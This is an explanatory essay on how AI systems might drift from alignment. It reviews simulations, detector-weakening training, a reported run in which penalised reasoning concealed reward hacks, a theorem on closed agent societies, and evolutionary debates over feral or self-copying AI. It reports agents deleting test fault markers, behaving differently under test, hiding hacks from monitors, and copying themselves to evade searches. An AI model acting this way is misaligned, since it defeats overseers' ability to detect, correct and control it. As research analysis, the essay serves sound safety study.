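Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents to see how quickly they might drift. All the agents start aligned. Each has its own fixed chance of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. After every step, the developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones. The new agents draw their chance of drifting and their detectability from the values already in the population.

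The share of aligned agents fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The decline slows because the developers soon catch most of the agents that drift quickly. Suppose 99% of agents drift after a day and 1% after a year. Most of the first group will be gone by the second day, and the stable agents will become the majority, even if nobody selects for stability on purpose.

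Most agents that remain at step t have roughly a 1/t chance or less of drifting per step. If an agent's chance of drifting undetected at step t is c/t, its chance of staying aligned through all t steps is roughly t<sup>−c</sup>. With c at 0.05, this is about 69% after a thousand steps and 49% after a million. The chance of drifting shrinks at every step, but the sum of these chances grows without limit, so the agent is certain to drift eventually, though slowly.

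The simulation assumes that an undetectable agent never becomes aligned again and never leaves the population, so it can't show that drift is certain in reality. It is more informative about the speed of drift, which depends heavily on the starting population. When Clymer and colleagues included fewer agents with a very low chance of drifting, misalignment had more time to build up before the decline slowed. A company that can easily find stable versions of its assistant is therefore in a much better position than one that needs many rounds of selection to find them.

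Clymer and colleagues give reasons why the problem might get harder or easier. Future agents may be better at recognising tests and may pass harmful ideas to one another, and they will go through more training and have longer memories. But AI systems can also do more of the work of looking for misalignment, and many people keep roughly the same values for years. Overall, Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice.

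### When training weakens the detector

A second model by Clymer and colleagues covers gradient descent, which adjusts one network instead of replacing agents. The whole network consists of four numbers: its capability, its alignment a, the detector's bias b and the detector's noise. The detector reports

min(1, (a + b) × noise)

where the noise varies around 1. Training rewards capability and a high reading. Occasionally it also pushes a down slightly, to represent batches of examples that happen to nudge the model the wrong way.

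The model goes wrong even with a noiseless detector. Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 0, and a few nudges lower a to 0.9. The detector's reading falls to 0.9, and training pushes it back up. Increasing a and increasing b raise the reading equally, so training does both, leaving a at 0.95 and b at 0.05. A second round leaves a at 0.90 and b at 0.10. After 20 rounds the model isn't aligned at all, but the reading is still 100%.

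Noise can also increase the detector's bias, even if nothing pushes the model towards misalignment. A noisy detector sometimes gives a fully aligned model a low reading, and training corrects this partly by shifting the detector towards higher readings.

Alignment no longer fell to zero when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for fooling the detector. There might be such a penalty in a real network if the detector relied on information that the model also needed for its work. Distorting that information to fool the detector could make the model worse at writing code, for example. This suggests that developers should prefer detectors that a model can't fool without losing ability, though nobody knows how much ability it would lose in practice.

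A mistake at Google provides a partial test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

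If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for words about hacking would have thought it was improving.

In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This is good evidence that training against a detector can weaken it. It doesn't support the other half of the hypothesis, that models drift towards misalignment by chance, because the reward for high scores gave this model a strong incentive to hack. The size of the effect may vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their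 reasoning than OpenAI's models.

### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe at the same time. If this were a theorem, it would rule out one kind of stability, whatever the agents' architecture or starting goals.

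The proof treats a society as a probability distribution P over all possible texts. It compares P with an ideal distribution π*, which gives nearly all its probability to texts that people would consider safe. In every round, the agents generate N texts, filter them by their own standards, and retrain on what is left. The society is isolated if its next state Θ<sub>t+1</sub> depends only on its current state Θ<sub>t</sub>, with no further information about π*. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

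I(π*; Θ<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(π*; Θ<sub>t</sub>)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one can learn about π* from the society's state. In the same way, someone who photocopies a photocopy can't recover details that the first copy lost.

Under the inequality, a closed society cannot gain information about human values, but it could keep what it has. Wang and colleagues use a sampling argument to show that it loses information. If a kind of safe reply has probability p, the chance that none of the N texts contains it is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For a reply with a probability of one in 10,000, this chance is about 37% with 10,000 texts and 90% with 1,000. They then assume that whenever the sample contains nothing similar to such a reply, training makes the reply less likely by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error. Rare safe behaviour would therefore tend to become rarer.

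Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which may not hold for real networks. A model can keep refusing to help with poisons while it trains on arithmetic, although training on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals. We can't tell from the proof how often this happens.

Wang and colleagues' measure of safety can also rate a harmless society as much less safe than a harmful one. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up π*(z) ln(π*(z)/P(z)) over all texts z, and a higher divergence counts as less safe. Suppose the ideal distribution, π*, divides its probability equally among 1,000 safe replies. A society that gives harmful replies half the time, and otherwise follows the ideal, has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. A society that never gives a harmful reply, but uses ten of the safe ones 99% of the time, has a divergence of about 4.5.

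Under Wang and colleagues' theorem, safety can be lost either when probability leaks to unsafe texts or when it collapses onto a few safe ones. A refund assistant that answered nearly every question with "I'll ask a colleague" would count as having lost safety. In their final corollary, they claim only that isolated societies "typically" move in this direction, which is weaker than their headline claim.

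Besides isolation, the proof requires every agent to retrain in every round only on the latest texts. A society that kept one frozen copy of the original model and used it to check the others could preserve whatever that copy contained without outside help. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest comparing agents with the original model and restoring a safe version if they have changed too much. The theorem therefore applies to societies in which nothing learned stays fixed, and it is a reason to keep a stable reference, such as a frozen copy of the original model.

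#### The evidence from Moltbook

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theory with examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced they had joined and began writing doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents contributed details and described the exercise as hypothetical. Another bot repeatedly replied to a post urging AIs to go on strike with the same bland compliment about software.

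These examples show that agents often go along with one another, which Vaid's experiments on copied cheating show more rigorously. The examples hardly test the theorem. Wang and colleagues chose them, and the theorem is about agents that retrain on their own output, whereas a conversation can change what an agent writes without changing its weights. The agents that invented a religion may also have been role-playing. In another example, which Wang and colleagues classify as a collusion attack, an agent posted a secret access key and others advised replacing it immediately, as a security expert would.

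Their experiment is closer to the theory. They ran two closed systems based on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then attacked the agents with prompts designed to get round their refusals. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The second system resisted the attacks for longer, but its performance on a truthfulness test declined faster.

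Harmfulness was already high at the start, so the attacks often worked before any self-training. The experiment also had no comparison group that trained on outside material for 20 rounds, so the decline might come from continued training in general rather than from isolation. Several proposed remedies let in outside information, such as having people review the agents' texts or adding real-world data, but the proof doesn't show how much would be enough.

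### Machinery that maintains itself

The models so far all involve developers who set up the system and could, in principle, stop it. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry consider machinery that needs no people, because it obtains its own energy and materials and builds its own replacement parts. *Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces their theory that such a system would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever goals it began with. They conclude that the only safe course is not to build it.

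The argument begins with the fact that hardware wears out. The system therefore has to keep making new parts, and both the parts and the code they store will vary. Variants that do more to keep themselves, or the machines that contain them, in existence will become more common, even if none of them has a goal of surviving. Machines and living things also need different conditions. Making chips, for example, requires melting silicon at about 1,400°C. Over time, selection would favour variants whose side effects make the surroundings better for machines, at the expense of life.

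In this theory, the fixed substrate causes the drift. Different starting goals all lead to the same result because the hardware's needs stay the same. Ellen and Landry argue that the system's own safeguards can't prevent this, because a controller would have to predict how every variant will affect a complicated world, and the controller is itself made of parts that vary.

Some readers have objected that selection needs a population, and a single superintelligent system has no competitors. Ellen replies that the system's parts and pieces of code are the population. This seems right as far as it goes, since parts can spread at different rates within one system. Others point out that computers already copy software almost perfectly and can correct errors by comparing copies. Ellen answers that comparison can repair a flipped bit but can't show whether newly learned code will cause harm in a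 situation that has never come up.

That answer shows why control can't be perfect, but imperfect control can still prevent a variant from spreading. If a variant would otherwise grow by 1% a year relative to others, and inspections remove 5% of it each year, it will become rarer. To show that drift is inevitable, Ellen and Landry would have to show that some harmful variants will always grow faster than the system can remove them. They argue for this from the complexity of the world, but they haven't measured the rate of growth or the rate of removal.

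Ellen expects the process to cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most. This estimate rests partly on extrapolating growth in energy use, which would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Growth would have to stop long before then, and the calculation would apply equally to a human civilisation that kept growing at the same rate. One reader agreed that selection would act on such a system but thought its effects might still be unmeasurable when the Sun dies. The theory's claim that safety is impossible in principle therefore depends on how fast selection acts, which nobody has established.

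### Breeding and natural selection

Some biologists and philosophers disagree about a nearer prospect, in which people still build the machines but lose control over which AI systems multiply. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans, because competition would produce systems that protect themselves and seek power. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that this depends on who does the selecting. They argued that people choose which AI systems to copy and can favour obedient ones, much as farmers bred docile cattle. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning they reproduced without human supervision.

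In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where AI systems reproduce in an open environment. In ecosystem scenarios, cheating, parasitism and deception tend to evolve even in very simple systems, as they did in Tierra. Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards an ecosystem, and that the breeder scenario is less safe than it looks.

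One objection to comparing AI development with animal breeding is that breeders select for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield in cows, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. The example isn't very reassuring, since a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software can affect the systems that monitor it. But Boudry is right that being able to escape is different from having a goal that escape would serve.

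They also disagree about how much control people have at present. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues point out that users may select for different traits from those the developer wanted. A platform might select for keeping people's attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry compares this to dog breeding, in which thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and says that harmful AI bred this way would still reflect human intentions. Human control over selection matters for predicting whether AI systems will become selfish, but it matters less to the original developer, whose intended goals have disappeared either way.

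The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own software, is hard to classify. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. Both descriptions fit, since people chose the tests, yet one agent still got a perfect score by deleting the markers that revealed its fault. Breeding can therefore produce traits that the breeder is trying to prevent, as also happened in Ofria's experiment with digital organisms. He controlled reproduction completely, but programs that slowed down only in the test still evolved.

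#### Imperfect control

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that tests miss such traits because breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behaviour in tests reveals little about rare failures. If a version of the refund assistant forges a receipt in one job out of a million, it has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 test jobs without forging any. The company would then copy that version along with its fault.

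Imperfect attempts to stop AI systems from copying themselves could also make the problem worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the case made by Müller and colleagues, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an agent, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a search. If the search removes 99.9% of the others, about 1,000 ordinary copies remain, and the share of hidden copies rises from 0.01% to about 9%. If all the survivors multiply equally and the search runs again, about 99% of the remaining copies will be hidden.

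Boudry accepts this and expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. Boudry thinks the likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have well-behaved AI systems to help them. Müller and colleagues respond that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They don't think evolution produced these cases, but they think self-copying could allow an ecosystem to develop.

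Boudry also argues that deception currently lowers an AI system's chance of being copied, because companies retrain models that deceive people. But Google's training run suggests that when developers penalise the signs of bad behaviour, the behaviour may increase even as its signs become rarer.

Biology gives some support to each side. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, reports that domestication is not always one-way, though it often leaves organisms less able to thrive without people. One reader of Boudry's essay argued that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system might similarly keep much of its training for some time, but that would reflect slow change, not a lasting limit on how far it could drift.

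#### Thresholds for intervention

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into criteria they can check. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with its software and surroundings. The table gives examples of these for the refund assistant.

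| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| It can copy itself or start new instances | The assistant starts a second assistant on a busy day |
| Changes persist and pass to copies | The new assistant receives the old one's notes |
| Something produces variation | Each assistant rewrites its own notes and instructions |
| Something selects among variants | The company keeps the assistants with the best ratings |
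| It can act on the outside world | The assistants can use the payment system and a web browser |

A single assistant could start a lineage if the company let it create new assistants and pass its notes on to them, even if they all used the same frozen model. Testing the model alone wouldn't show whether this had happened.

Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to record the lineage of instructions, memories, tools and modified models. They would also forbid agents to obtain computing power or release themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its makers could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these are rules that a system either follows or breaks, so they are easier to enforce than a general warning. The proposals don't set a numerical limit on evolvability, which nobody yet knows how to measure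 in an AI system.

### Fixing a part on purpose

Developers could try to limit drift by storing a system's goals in a separate module that nothing else can change. Storage errors would not be a serious problem. Suppose the module contains a billion bits, each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between hourly checks, and each check restores the majority value. With five copies, an error survives only if at least three copies of the same bit flip within the hour, which has about a one in 10<sup>17</sup> chance of happening. The module would last about 11,000 years on average before its first lasting error. With seven copies, it would last about three billion years.

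These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent, so they don't cover an attacker who changes every copy or a faulty update that reaches all of them. More importantly, preserving the text of a goal doesn't preserve what the system does with it. The refund assistant's module might contain the instruction "help the customer", while the network that reads it has learned to treat whatever earns a good rating as help. The module could stay intact for three billion years while the assistant kept giving unnecessary refunds. To keep the goal's effect constant, developers would also have to freeze the part of the system that interprets it, but that part has to learn about new situations for the system to remain useful.

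Michael Conrad, a computer scientist who studied how living things process information, described a general version of this problem in the 1980s. He argued that no system can be highly programmable, highly efficient and highly evolvable at the same time. A system is programmable if people can write down rules for it and know what each part will do. This requires engineers to prevent the parts from influencing one another in ways the rules don't cover. But evolution often uses such influences, as it did in Thompson's circuit.

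Programmable systems also tend to be fragile. Changing one instruction in an ordinary program usually breaks it, so random changes seldom lead to slightly better programs. In proteins, by contrast, many weak forces between the parts hold the shape, so replacing one amino acid often changes it only a little, and selection can act on these small differences. The trade-off is that a protein's behaviour is harder to work out from its sequence than a short program's is from its code.

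Neural networks are more like proteins in this respect. A small change in the weights usually makes a small change in the output, which is why gradient descent works, but people can't easily tell what any particular weight does. Conrad's trade-off suggests that the better a goal module can adapt to new situations, the harder it will be to inspect. This is a general argument and not a measured law, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much adaptability a given safeguard will take away. Fixing one part also need not stop the whole system from adapting, since bacteria have kept almost the same genetic code for billions of years and still evolve new abilities.

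People could control the copying of AIs instead of their goals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want this control to be centralised and complete. Complete control is no longer possible for models whose weights are already public, but a company can still decide which versions of its own assistant to run.

Complete control would be slow if people had to approve every new variant. Ten reviewers who each spent an hour per variant could approve about 20,000 a year. The Avida populations in which Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler functions went through an average of 12.2 million genotypes each, so reviewing one population would take about 600 years. The company could save time by letting variants multiply freely in a sealed test environment and reviewing only those it planned to release, but it would then depend on its tests to detect whatever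 had evolved there.

A more ordinary drawback of a locked rule is that it stays in force when circumstances change. Suppose the company locks in the rule that its assistant must check a parcel's tracking record before giving a refund. This would stop the assistant from refunding people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. But if the courier firm collapsed and its tracking records disappeared, the assistant would have to refuse a refund to every customer with a lost parcel until somebody at the company changed the rule.
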